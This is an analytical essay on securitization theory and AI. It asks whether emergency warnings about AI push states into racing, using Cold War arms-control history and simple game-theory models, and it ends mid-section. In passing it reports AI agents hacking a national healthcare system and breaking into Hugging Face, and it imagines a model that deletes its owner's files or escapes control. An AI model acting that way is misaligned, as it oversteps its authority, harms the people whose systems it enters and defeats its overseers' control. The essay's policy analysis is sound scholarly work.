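# Securitization of AI: how emergency warnings can speed up competition between states

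## What securitization theory says, and the claim about AI

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics. Scholars of international relations in Copenhagen developed the idea from the late 1980s to explain why governments treat some problems as emergencies and leave others, often deadlier ones, to ordinary policy. Applied to artificial intelligence, the idea leads to the claim that when a government declares an AI emergency, AI moves from cooperative handling (shared rules, open research, joint testing, agreements between states) to national-security handling by defence, intelligence and export-control bodies, which speeds up competition between states.

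On 2 December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont told the US Senate that AI is a national emergency. He wanted a pause on advanced AI systems and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. Neither proposal calls for a race with another country. His declaration also had no legal force, since only the president can declare a national emergency, as Gioino noted in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (2026). Suppose a president made the declaration and officials in a rival country studied it. They might conclude that AI has become dangerous and that everyone should slow down. Or they might conclude that the Americans have built something powerful enough to frighten its makers, that the American military will soon control it, and that their own country has to hurry. People who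 worry about emergency warnings expect officials to reach the second conclusion.

### The parts of the theory

The standard statement of securitization theory is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, who, with their colleagues, are known as the Copenhagen School. The theory starts from the observation that some utterances are actions as well as descriptions. A person who says "I promise", for example, has made a promise. In his 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver treated "security" as a word of this kind. An official who calls a development a security problem thereby claims a right to use whatever means are needed to stop it.

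Richard Nixon's 1971 campaign against drugs illustrates the theory's terms. A *securitizing move* is an attempt to present an issue as a threat to survival. Nixon made his in a special message to Congress, writing that drug abuse had "assumed the dimensions of a national emergency", according to *Campaign against drugs* (1971) in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. He warned that if the country could not destroy the drug menace, the menace would in time destroy the country. The *referent object* is whatever the speaker wants to protect, which for Nixon was the nation. He described heroin as a poison in "the nation's lifestream", whereas a doctor might have described an illness affecting some 250,000 addicts.

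The *audience* is the people whose acceptance the move needs. Nixon needed Congress, because he wanted a law creating a special office in the White House to direct the nine federal agencies then working on drugs. *Exceptional measures* are actions that normal rules or procedures would not allow, such as secrecy, emergency spending or trade bans. In *Executive Order 11599*, Nixon (1971) set up the office at once, on the ground that the matter could not wait for legislation. Congress passed the law the following March, a clear sign that it accepted the move. The example fits the definition of exceptional measures less well, because presidents routinely issue executive orders, and a strict reader could deny that anything outside normal politics happened that June.

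Buzan and his co-authors also listed three conditions that help a move succeed. The speaker has to tell a story with a threat to survival, a point of no return and a way out. The speaker also needs a position of authority. Finally, it helps if the threat has features that people already connect with danger. Nixon met the first two conditions, and news coverage helped him meet the third. Time's *The New Public Enemy No. 1* reported that addiction was mounting among American soldiers in Vietnam and spreading into the white middle class. The magazine also reported that some politicians thought heroin could force an American withdrawal from Southeast Asia, and that Nixon acted to prevent this. Motives like this are why Wæver warned that power holders can always try to securitize an issue to gain control over it.

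Wæver thought most issues would be better handled without securitization. *Desecuritization* means returning an issue from emergency handling to ordinary politics, and his slogan for it was "less security, more politics!" He argued that the word "security" leads people to think in terms of threat and defence and to give the state the leading role. This way of thinking suits a hostile army but is a poor fit for environmental damage, because nobody intends the damage and there is no opponent to defeat.

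Wæver's main evidence was Cold War Europe. The communist governments of the East treated almost any contact between their societies and the West as a threat to the system's survival, and used this to justify repression. Western pressure for change gave them the excuse. Willy Brandt's Ostpolitik, West Germany's policy of engagement with the East, accepted the status quo and removed some of the threats the regimes could point to, so both sides could treat more of their dealings as trade, culture or human rights diplomacy. Wæver argued that this policy led to a softening that helped make the revolutions of 1989 possible, though he did not credit it with causing them. He explained the collapse itself as a securitizing move that failed, because nobody in the ruling elites would step forward to call for order in the final crisis. The example suggests that, when states are rivals, one side's conduct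 can make it easier or harder for the other side's leaders to declare an emergency.

### Two amendments and a limit

Copenhagen writers have never quite settled who securitizes an issue. In 1995 Wæver held that something is a security problem when elites declare it to be one. The 1998 book made success depend on the audience's acceptance, but gave little guidance on who the audience is or how a researcher could tell that it had accepted. Stritzel (2007) found the concepts often too vague and saw tensions within the argument. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review by Thierry Balzacq, Sarah Léonard and Jan Ruzicka, collects similar complaints from across the field.

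Balzacq's own amendment to the theory emphasizes the setting over the words. The same sentence can persuade or fail to persuade depending on who speaks, what the listeners already know and what has just happened. His review also distinguishes moral support from a formal mandate, using an example from the political scientist Paul Roe. In 2003 Tony Blair failed to persuade the British public that Britain should invade Iraq, but he won the vote in Parliament, which was enough for Britain to take part.

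Sanders had the opposite problem, with considerable moral support but no vote of Congress behind him. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, though agreeing that a risk exists falls well short of agreeing to emergency powers. His reputation may also have weakened his warning, because alarm is unsurprising from a known sceptic. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* counts him among the foremost AI sceptics in Congress.

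The other amendment does not require a dramatic speech. Researchers whom others group as the Paris School, among them Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans, study the daily work of police officers, border guards and intelligence officers. They argue that these professionals' databases and routines can turn an issue such as migration into a security matter before any minister calls it one. Tugba Basaran similarly argues that governments have often used ordinary legislation to create measures that look exceptional, such as waiting zones inside airports. If that is right, Nixon's use of an ordinary executive order does not rule out calling the case securitization. It also means that AI could come to be handled as a national-security matter through export licences and procurement contracts, without an emergency speech.

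All of these versions describe how an issue becomes a security issue, but none can establish whether the threat is real. A false warning can succeed where a true one fails, so a researcher who shows that a politician has securitized AI has not shown that the politician exaggerated. The facts can still affect how well a warning succeeds. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), which applies the theory to artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most intellectual work), argues that if AI systems come close to giving one side a decisive military advantage, the technology itself will increasingly support the security framing.

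### The claim as five links

A *danger signal* is a public statement or event indicating that an AI system could cause serious harm. A *race signal* is a public statement or event that gives a state reason to think it must develop AI faster than a rival.

Sanders's speech was a danger signal. US Vice President JD Vance sent a race signal when he cautioned European allies against partnering with authoritarian regimes. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites this episode as part of a wider habit of equating leadership in AI with national security. The paper objects that this habit turns choices about regulation, which reasonable people could settle in several ways, into yes-or-no questions about national survival, and that regulation then loses.

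A single statement can signal both a danger and a useful capability. Hindustan Times reported that Sanders, in his speech, cited the Australian prime minister's disclosure that an OpenAI agent had hacked into the country's healthcare system. A health minister who reads this learns of a danger, while a military planner in a third country learns that an American company has software that can break into a government's systems, and may want similar software.

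The claim about AI holds only if warnings of danger end up prompting states to race each other. It can be broken into five steps, any of which can fail.

1. Someone chooses a referent object. A warning can put humanity in that place, which scholars call macrosecuritization, or it can put a nation there. Sanders did both, with an emergency that was national and a threat to "the future of humanity". The claim assumes that the nation crowds out the wider object. It would count against this link if the speeches and laws that follow a warning went on protecting people in general and named no rival country.

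2. Officials abroad read the warning as news of power. A system that can do great harm can presumably do other things as well, and a rival government may want those things for itself. The link fails if foreign ministers and planners cite the warning as a reason for caution in their own programmes. It also fails if they learn nothing from it, because they already knew what the system could do.

3. The audience accepts an emergency. *High vs. Low AGI* expects little resistance where people have no direct experience with which to contradict an abstract threat. Events in 2026 give some reason to doubt this. In September Donald Trump called fears of a superintelligence that could threaten human existence a hoax, promised not to hinder the industry and announced an "AI Force", as CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* reported. The one person with the power to declare the emergency had rejected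 the danger and backed faster development anyway. A refusal like his counts against the link, and so would a Congress that answered a warning with an ordinary bill. But his refusal is poor comfort to anyone worried about a race. Leaders can speed up without accepting that AI is dangerous, and a rival's visible technical success, a so-called Sputnik moment, can give them an emergency of a different kind.

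4. Security bodies take over. The original theory is thin at this point. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of the United States, the European Union and China, credits it with explaining how AI reached the security agenda but finds in it only limited insight into how governments then act on the threat. In China, by the same account, the state treats threats as challenges to social stability and national development and responds with comprehensive regulation, so a takeover there might look quite unlike one in Washington. Once in charge, security agencies can classify information and decide who takes part in a programme. Evidence against the link would be civilian regulators who keep the lead after a warning, with research still open and joint testing still under way. Given the Paris School's findings, anyone checking would have to look at budgets and licensing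 rules as well as speeches.

5. The rival responds by going faster. This step rests on an older idea, the security dilemma. One state acts to protect itself, other states cannot tell whether it means to defend or attack, and they take precautions that leave everybody less secure, in the summary given by Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025). A rival that kept to its old pace, or replied with an offer of talks, would count against the link. So would a rival whose acceleration had begun before the warning.

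The claim holds for a particular warning only if all five links hold. If each link had a 70% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold about one time in six. The links are surely not independent, since a president who has already named China as the enemy makes several of the later ones more likely, so the figure is only a reminder that a chain of plausible steps can be improbable as a whole. It is harder still to show that a warning "speeds up" competition, because the competition must move faster than it would have without the warning, and American and Chinese developers were competing over AI well before any senator called it an emergency.

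## Whose survival is at stake, a nation's or humanity's

In May 2023 hundreds of scientists and company executives signed a one-sentence statement, published by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In 2019 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US president and Congress, had also presented AI as a security matter, but its members worried most about China. A government persuaded by the statement would want agreements with other countries, while one persuaded by the commission would want to stay ahead of China. Whether warnings speed up competition therefore depends partly on who people think is in danger.

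### Why humanity is hard to defend

Buzan and Wæver's *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009) introduced macrosecuritization, which covers any securitization above the level of the state. The concept was meant to fill a gap in their own theory. Copenhagen School writers had concentrated on what they call the middle level of world politics, where states and similar groups treat one another as friends or enemies. They expected most securitization to happen there because groups can easily present each other as threats. A speaker who wants to protect something much smaller or larger, such as one person or the whole species, also struggles to find an audience.

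A president who says the nation is in danger can ask a legislature for money and troops, but humanity as a whole has no legislature. A nation can also compare itself with foreigners. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) suggest in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that a clearly defined "other" strengthens a group's sense of identity, which may be why states and civilizations endure as referent objects. A hostile superintelligence could in principle be that "other" for humanity, but no one has encountered one, while American officials can regularly read about new Chinese AI models.

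National emergency declarations also tend to have more legal force than international ones. Most countries have legislation that gives officials extra powers in a national emergency. Vuori points out in *Chinese Macrosecuritization* (2024) that when an international body declares a climate emergency, it mostly records that the danger exists and is serious. He also finds that the grandest language is not always the most effective. Campaigners against nuclear weapons had long warned of the end of civilization, but the campaign that led to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons described the suffering of the people a bomb would hit. The treaty's success has been limited, since no state with nuclear weapons has joined it.

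Large-scale alarm does not necessarily bring countries together. Buzan and Wæver proposed four examples of macrosecuritization: the Cold War, the campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change and the US-led war on terror. In the Cold War, each camp treated the other as the danger and claimed to defend a way of life that it thought best for everybody. Vuori identifies four kinds of universal claim that speakers make in such cases: offering an ideology to all humanity, asserting the superior rights of one group, defending international institutions such as state sovereignty, and warning of physical harm to humanity or the planet.

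The extinction statement warned of physical harm. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay on AI is closer to a Cold War warning, because it presents the United States as the representative of a threatened "free world". A reader who accepts its argument could conclude that racing China serves humanity.

### Naming an enemy or describing a hazard

People who agree about what is in danger can still disagree about where the danger comes from. In *threat-based framing*, it comes from an enemy and the response is defence, while in *risk-based framing*, it comes from conditions that could cause harm and the response is precaution. Olaf Corry drew this distinction in a 2012 article on climate politics. Hobson and Corry (2023) restate it in *Existential security*, where a threat leads directly to harm and a risk makes harm possible at some later time.

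Suppose an American official worries that AI agents could shut down the electricity grid. She can say that the Chinese military is preparing such an attack, and ask for a stronger deterrent. Or she can say that power companies run old software that any competent agent could break into, and ask for money to replace it. The software would need replacing even if the United States had no enemies.

Mark Rhinard and colleagues (2024) applied the distinction between threats and risks to how countries adapt to climate change, with ordinary politics as a third category. In Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's version of their work, threat-based framing justifies exceptional measures such as secrecy, risk-based framing justifies precautions such as safety margins, and ordinary politics leaves people free to trade one good against another. Under ordinary politics, an official might have to argue that safer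 software is worth a higher electricity bill.

Risk-based framing appeals to people worried about a race because extra safety testing of American models gives Chinese planners little new to fear. Both pairs of researchers acknowledge a drawback. Unlike an enemy, who can surrender, the possibility of an accident never quite goes away, so officials can keep justifying new precautions and monitoring indefinitely. Hobson and Corry worry that security could spread into everything this way.

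### How American institutions describe the danger

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells wanted to know which of these framings Americans use. They collected 25 speech acts, meaning official documents and public statements by people or bodies with some authority. These came from US government institutions, technical and scientific organisations, and two news outlets, CNN and The New York Times. The researchers labelled passages in each text with codes. They took their first codes from securitization theory and added others after a round of reading, for a total of thirty. Software counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

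"Security" was the most frequent reported code, with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Threat" had 383 and "adversary" 255. "Militarization" coincided with "adversary" 18 times and never with "catastrophic", while "regulation" coincided with "risk" 66 times and with "adversary" once. In these texts, writers seem to have discussed catastrophe and military rivalry mostly in separate places.

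Two official documents show the contrast best. In the report by the National Security Commission on AI, 10.67% of all codings were for militarization and 3.34% for regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on safe AI, the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%, and "risk" alone made up 42.24%. The commission's report also mentioned China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute that count to the interim report of November 2019. The exact figure deserves some caution because it is surprisingly high for that report, and the commission published a much longer final report in 2021.

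The researchers' main explanation is that institutions write according to their mandates. Congress had set up the commission to study AI and national security, so its focus on rivals and armed forces is unsurprising. Politics may also matter, since most of the threat-based documents date from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. But the researchers call this evidence inconclusive, partly because Trump's 2020 order on trustworthy AI in federal agencies leans towards the risk-based approach.

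If mandates matter this much, the causal chain may also run in reverse. The commission's report suggests that a government can first assign the subject to a security body, which then warns of a danger to the nation. Proponents of the causal chain assume that a speaker declares the nation in danger first and security bodies take over afterwards.

Most of the technical and scientific texts describe a danger to humanity rather than to a nation. They include three statements made in 2023 and 2024 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify these statements as risk-based macrosecuritization. The scientists warned of catastrophic or even existential risks, but they asked for research and "a prudent international governance regime" rather than extraordinary measures.

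The researchers put the 2023 extinction statement in a different category, threat-based macrosecuritization, because it mentions extinction, conveys urgency and compares AI with nuclear war. This classification is hard to defend because the statement names no enemy, proposes no exceptional measure, and uses the words "risk" and "risks". Under the researchers' own definitions, it could equally be grouped with the statements from the scientists' dialogues. They don't report testing whether a second coder would have sorted the texts the same way.

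| | Threat-based framing | Risk-based framing |
|---|---|---|
| The nation is in danger | National Security Commission on AI, 2019 | Biden's executive order, 2023 |
| Humanity is in danger | Extinction statement, 2023 (disputable) | International Dialogues on AI Safety, 2023–24 |

Twenty-five texts are also a small sample, and the researchers chose them. Nearly all predate 2025, so the study cannot describe the second Trump administration or the AI incidents of 2026. More seriously, it measures words and leaves out what governments did afterwards. Biden's order used the language of risk throughout, but it also used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make companies report on their largest models. His administration had restricted sales of advanced chips to China a year earlier, so the order alone gives a poor idea of how the United States was treating China. Trump then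 revoked the order on his first day back in office. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that risk-based framing supports more lasting and cooperative policy. They may be right, but their counts could not have shown this, and the conclusion rests on the theory and on other people's research.

### Shared dangers and named rivals

A warning that the nation is in danger does not necessarily lead to a race between states. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, following Buzan and Wæver, distinguish two ways national and global alarm can interact. In a *positive linkage*, states see the same threat, so one state's efforts to protect itself also protect others. In a *negative linkage*, states see each other as the threat.

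Biological weapons are their example of a positive linkage. A government that fears terrorists will use AI to design a virus may require developers at home to limit what their models can do in biology, and may tighten the checks on companies that sell synthetic DNA. These measures are meant to protect its own citizens, but preventing the virus from being built also protects people in other countries. The Chinese and American governments have the same reasons to worry about terrorists.

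In the negative case, states believe that whoever builds the most powerful AI first will have a decisive military advantage. Each state then spends more on development and takes less care, and agreements become harder to reach. At the extreme, a state that thought it was losing might bomb its rival's data centres before the rival could finish.

Some policies address both a nation's survival and humanity's. The US government could require AI companies to guard their model weights, the files that contain a trained system, so that China cannot steal them. The motive would be rivalry, but the files would also be harder for terrorists to steal.

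Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude from such cases that the referent object matters less than how a speaker describes the threat and what measures follow. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, reaches a compatible view about nuclear weapons. He wants governments to put humanity's survival first, but thinks they will do so only if they can present it as in their national interest.

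This is a problem for the first link in the usual claim about AI. An American president who calls AI a danger to the American nation does not provoke China unless he also says that the danger is China.

### Sears's explanation, and his critics

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, asked why states so rarely take extraordinary action to protect humanity. He finished his doctoral thesis on the question shortly before he died in March 2023. *Nathan A Sears 1987 2023*, a memorial page, reproduces his summaries of the thesis and his papers.

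Sears starts from the fact that no world government exists to speak or act for humanity, so the decision falls to the great powers. Within each of them, the view that humanity is at risk competes with the view that the nation is at risk. The first makes room for the powers to agree, while the second leads them to put their own power and security above everyone's survival. Sears writes that macrosecuritization fails when "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

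Stated this briefly, the explanation risks being circular, because the easiest way to tell which fear was greater is to see whether the powers agreed. Sears avoided this by naming three conditions that a researcher can look for separately: whether the distribution of power among states is stable, how much influence domestic groups have over the people who decide, and what leaders believe about the threats. He studied the attempt to control atomic energy between 1942 and 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1972, and AI since 2014.

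In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) explain similar failures differently. They argue that campaigns to save humanity end up attacking the system of sovereign states, because their remedies require states to give up control. Policy makers who work within that system tend to "eternalize" the danger instead, coming to believe that humanity can live with nuclear weapons or climate change indefinitely.

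If Sears is right, better relations between the United States and China could be enough to make an agreement on AI possible. If the other explanation is right, the two governments might become friendly and still refuse to let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

Hobson and Corry, who admired Sears's work, question whether he should have wanted macrosecuritization to succeed. In a 2020 paper, Sears had proposed "existential security", a policy framework with humankind as the thing to protect. Hobson and Corry reply that someone has to decide what humanity needs, and that whoever decides gains power. People have often used the words "humanity" and "civilization" to exclude others or justify violence against them. They also share Wæver's worry that using the language of security means adopting the state's habits. They fear that a small security elite would pursue its own interests around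 the world and present them as everyone's.

Their worry applies directly to proposals for AI. A worldwide limit on advanced systems would require someone to decide which ones are too dangerous, and the obvious candidates are the governments and companies that already have the best ones. A country that is behind might accept that the danger is real and still see the limit as a way to keep it behind. If the objection is correct, an appeal to humanity can be ineffective as well as unfair, because the other side distrusts the speaker.

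### Three Cold War tests

The Baruch Plan of 1946 failed, as these theories would lead one to expect. On 14 June the American financier Bernard Baruch told the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with mining. Its inspectors would work inside every country, and no great power could use its veto to shield a violator from punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

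Soviet delegates wanted the bombs destroyed before the controls were settled. Under Baruch's sequence, the United States would have remained the only country with atomic bombs throughout the transition, while foreign inspectors examined Soviet industry. Most members of the commission were also friendly to Washington. When the commission voted in December, the Soviet Union abstained, and the plan went no further.

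All three of Sears's conditions were unfavourable. Power was unstable, because one country had the bomb and another was working hard to get it. Soldiers and legislators in Washington did not want to give the weapon away. As for the leaders, Harry Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control, according to *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) by the same author. Stalin seems never to have considered it.

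The same author also thinks AI might follow the path of the nuclear bomb. When scientists first built the bomb, people disagreed about whether it endangered humanity. By the time most of them agreed that it did, armies and alliances depended on it, and getting rid of it had become very difficult.

The Baruch Plan's warning failed to stop a nuclear arms race that had already begun. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, because the United States had just destroyed two cities with the weapon.

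On 25 November 1969 Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and restricted American research on them to defence. He appealed to the survival of humanity, saying that mankind already held too many of the seeds of its own destruction, but his government's reasons were about national interest. The United States had nuclear weapons and little military use for germs, and an American programme would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass killing. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue from this episode that protecting a nation can be a first step towards protecting everyone. Countries gave up their programmes out of self-interest and later negotiated a treaty banning the weapons.

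The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, and Paxton and Yassif note in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* that the ban has been in force since 1975. It has no inspection system, which made it easy both to sign and to break. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in that programme who later moved to the United States, wrote in his memoirs that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon and assumed the Americans had just hidden their work more carefully.

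The convention was therefore a mixed success. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the American decision left the world with a lower risk of biological attack. This is plausible for the many countries that never started a programme, but much less so for the Soviet Union. The case also fits poorly with the view that warnings are what drive rivals to speed up, since Soviet leaders expanded their programme even after the United States had publicly shown restraint.

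Alarm over the risk of nuclear war led the United States and the Soviet Union to show restraint in 1963. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought them close to it, and their official messages had taken hours to arrive. Moscow once read its reply over the radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype line between their capitals, known as the hotline. That August, they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

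John F. Kennedy treated the missiles in Cuba as a threat to the American nation and named the Soviet Union as its source. By the definitions above, this was a negative linkage, and for thirteen days it had the effect one would fear. But both leaders also faced a common danger, because a mistake by either could have killed the people of both countries. Radioactive fallout was another shared danger. It fell in the rain on countries that had tested no nuclear weapons, and parents in many of them had learned that it was getting into their children's milk. When Kennedy called for a test ban the following June, he reminded Americans that they and the Russians breathed the same air.

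The treaty did little to slow the arms race. It allowed underground tests because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections were needed to catch cheating. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) notes that governments nevertheless later established a non-proliferation regime, and that during the Cold War they also accepted protocols and shared safety technology to make accidental or unauthorised use less likely.

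Baruch's failed proposal differed from the later agreements mostly in how much it required states to give up. He asked the United States to give up the most powerful weapon in existence and the Soviet Union to stop trying to get one. Nixon gave up a weapon that his own advisers thought nearly useless. Kennedy and Khrushchev gave up one way of testing but kept their bombs.

The agreements also differed in how much each side had to trust the other. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign inspectors and rely on an American promise to disarm later. The test ban needed no inspectors because each side could detect an atmospheric test from outside the other's borders. A hotline needs hardly any trust, since a government that doubts the messages can ignore them. The biological weapons treaty required trust because laboratories are easy to hide, and the Soviet Union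 violated it.

This supports Uchaev and Kvartalnov at least as well as Sears. The great powers were still rivals in 1963 and 1972, and they signed when a treaty left their sovereignty almost untouched. Sears can reply that leaders' beliefs had changed, as they surely had after the Cuban missile crisis. Three cases are too few to settle the matter, especially when their outcomes are the reason historians know them so well.

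Appealing to humanity also made little difference. Baruch, Kennedy and Nixon all did so, but the agreements reached under Kennedy and Nixon served each government's own interests as well, in ways it could explain to its generals.

Advanced AI is more like nuclear weapons in 1946 than biological weapons in 1969. Armies and companies expect a great deal from it, and an outsider cannot easily tell what a data centre is training. A treaty to limit it would therefore face both of the problems that the Baruch Plan faced. A smaller arrangement, like the AI-incident channel that Washington announced with Beijing in September 2026, requires about as little of each side as the hotline did.

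## Why a report of danger is also a report of power

The atomic bombs that Bernard Baruch hoped to put under international control existed partly because of a warning. On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had drafted. In the letter, reproduced in Carnegie Endowment's *Einstein's Nuclear Warning* (2005), Einstein wrote that recent work on uranium might lead to "extremely powerful bombs of a new type", and that a single one, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port. He added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. He suggested that the government look for uranium ore and help the physicists find money to speed up their experiments.

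Roosevelt could hardly have learned that a bomb could destroy an American port without also learning that it could destroy a German one. Officials who hear that an AI model can find unknown flaws in banking software can likewise infer that it could be used against a rival's banks, and raise their estimates of both the danger and the advantage.

The inference from danger to power is strongest when people can direct the harm. A model that finds flaws in software endangers whoever its user decides to attack. A model that ignores instructions and deletes its owner's files is also dangerous, but militaries would not want it, and a report about it might make AI look less useful. Some events show both kinds of danger. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, officials could learn that the agents were hard to control and good at breaking in. A planner who thought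 engineers could fix the control problem would still want agents like them.

Einstein was warning about a weapon that somebody would aim, so his letter ought to be a favourable case for the inference.

### Three governments learn about fission

After the economist Alexander Sachs brought him Einstein's letter on 11 October, Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee and provided only $6,000 for research. The full industrial effort began more than two years later, on the day before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. By then British scientists had concluded that a bomb was feasible and could be ready in time to affect the war. This conclusion probably did more to secure the funding than Einstein's warning about how destructive a bomb would be.

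Germany had received a similar warning earlier. In April 1939 the chemist Paul Harteck wrote to the War Office in Berlin about an explosive far more powerful than any existing one, according to the US Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*. He said it would give the first country to use it "an unsurpassable advantage". The War Office backed uranium research months before Roosevelt read Einstein's letter, so Einstein was right to suspect that the Germans were interested.

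By the middle of 1941, however, German researchers had come to think that making weapons-grade uranium would be very expensive and might not succeed. They were right about the expense. American fears of a German bomb peaked a year later. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence about the German programme and was judging its progress by that of his own side.

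British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German atomic project was making no progress toward a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, would not rely on this, because failing to see a bomb programme did not prove that there wasn't one. In November 1944 an Allied team in Strasbourg found strong evidence that the Germans had never got beyond research. The American project continued, and the United States used its bombs against Japan. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes Einstein as saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail. The paper describes this as a letter to Roosevelt, but its source is a 1947 issue of Newsweek, and Roosevelt had died in 1945.

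Japanese physicists also warned their army about fission. In early 1943 a group of Japanese experts concluded that the United States was probably trying to build an atomic bomb. They thought Japan might need ten years or more to make one, and little further work followed.

All three governments learned that the new weapon would be extraordinarily powerful and looked into it. Only the Americans, working with the British, believed they could build it soon enough and had the money to try. News that a weapon would be powerful can lead a government to start an inexpensive research programme, but the government needs some confidence that the effort will succeed before it turns that programme into a race.

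Szilard himself persuaded physicists in the United States to stop publishing results that would help a bomb-maker. The Department of Energy credits this secrecy with unexpectedly hindering German reactor research. In January 1941 the German physicist Walter Bothe made an error that led his colleagues to rule out graphite for their reactors, and because the American results were secret, they could not discover the mistake from the journals. They had to rely on heavy water, which was scarce and expensive.

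But silence can also reveal a secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed the reason, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and those that discuss secrecy disagree about it. Katja Grace found that Szilard's efforts at secrecy had limited or ambiguous success, while Toby Ord stressed that Soviet spies got past even the Manhattan Project's security. An AI company therefore can't be sure that keeping quiet about a dangerous model will protect anyone.

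### A worked example

A simple game with arbitrary numbers illustrates how a warning can lead to either restraint or a race.

Two equally matched states each decide whether to race for a powerful AI system or hold back. Each state that races adds a probability *q* of a disaster in which each state loses *D*, which is 100 throughout. If only one state races, it gains *V* and the other loses *L*. If both race, each has an even chance of gaining *V* or losing *L*.

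| What happens | What a state can expect |
|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 |
| It races alone | V − qD |
| Its rival races alone | −L − qD |
| Both race | (V − L)/2 − 2qD |

If a state expects its rival to hold back, holding back as well gives it 0, so it does better by racing only if V is greater than qD. If it expects the rival to race, joining in adds another qD of expected damage but replaces a certain loss of L with an even chance of gaining V or losing L, an average improvement of (V + L)/2. It therefore does better by racing if (V + L)/2 is greater than qD.

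| q | V | L | Race alone | Left behind | Both race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 10 | 5 | −15 | −10 | Both race (prisoner's dilemma) |
| 0.2 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −30 | −40 | Both hold back |
| 0.2 | 30 | 30 | 10 | −50 | −40 | Both race (prisoner's dilemma) |
| 0.2 | 10 | 40 | −10 | −60 | −55 | Depends on trust (stag hunt) |

With a 5% chance of disaster and modest stakes, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both race and end up with a payoff of −10, although both would get 0 if neither raced. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. If a warning raises the estimated chance of disaster to 20% without changing the stakes, racing is never the better choice and both states hold back, which is what most people who issue warnings hope for.

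If the warning also triples the stakes to 30, both states race again, even though they now believe the technology is four times as dangerous as they first thought and each expects to lose 40 instead of 10. With V and L equal, a warning that quadruples the danger produces restraint only if it less than doubles the stakes.

When V is 10 and L is 40, the game is a *stag hunt*. The name comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, though any of them can leave to catch a hare. Neither state wants to race alone, because winning is worth too little, but being left behind is so bad that each will race if it expects the other to. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. If L were 80, that chance would have to be more than about 71%.

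The wording of a warning therefore matters. A scientist might tell her parliament that a new AI system has a one-in-five chance of escaping control. That alone raises q. If she adds that the system could read any rival's secrets, she also raises V. If she says that no country without one could stay independent, she raises L, and her listeners may want to race even if they don't want to dominate anyone. All three statements could be true, so asking her to leave some out could mean asking her to tell parliament less than she knows.

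The game also assumes that both governments believe the same numbers. If Washington and Beijing both accept the 20% figure, but Washington puts the stakes at 10 and Beijing puts them at 30, Washington holds back and Beijing races. A warning that convinces only one government that the prize is larger can therefore lead it to race and leave its more cautious rival worse off.

### When rivals can see each other's progress

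States racing to build AI can take more or less care over safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each team has a level of skill and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

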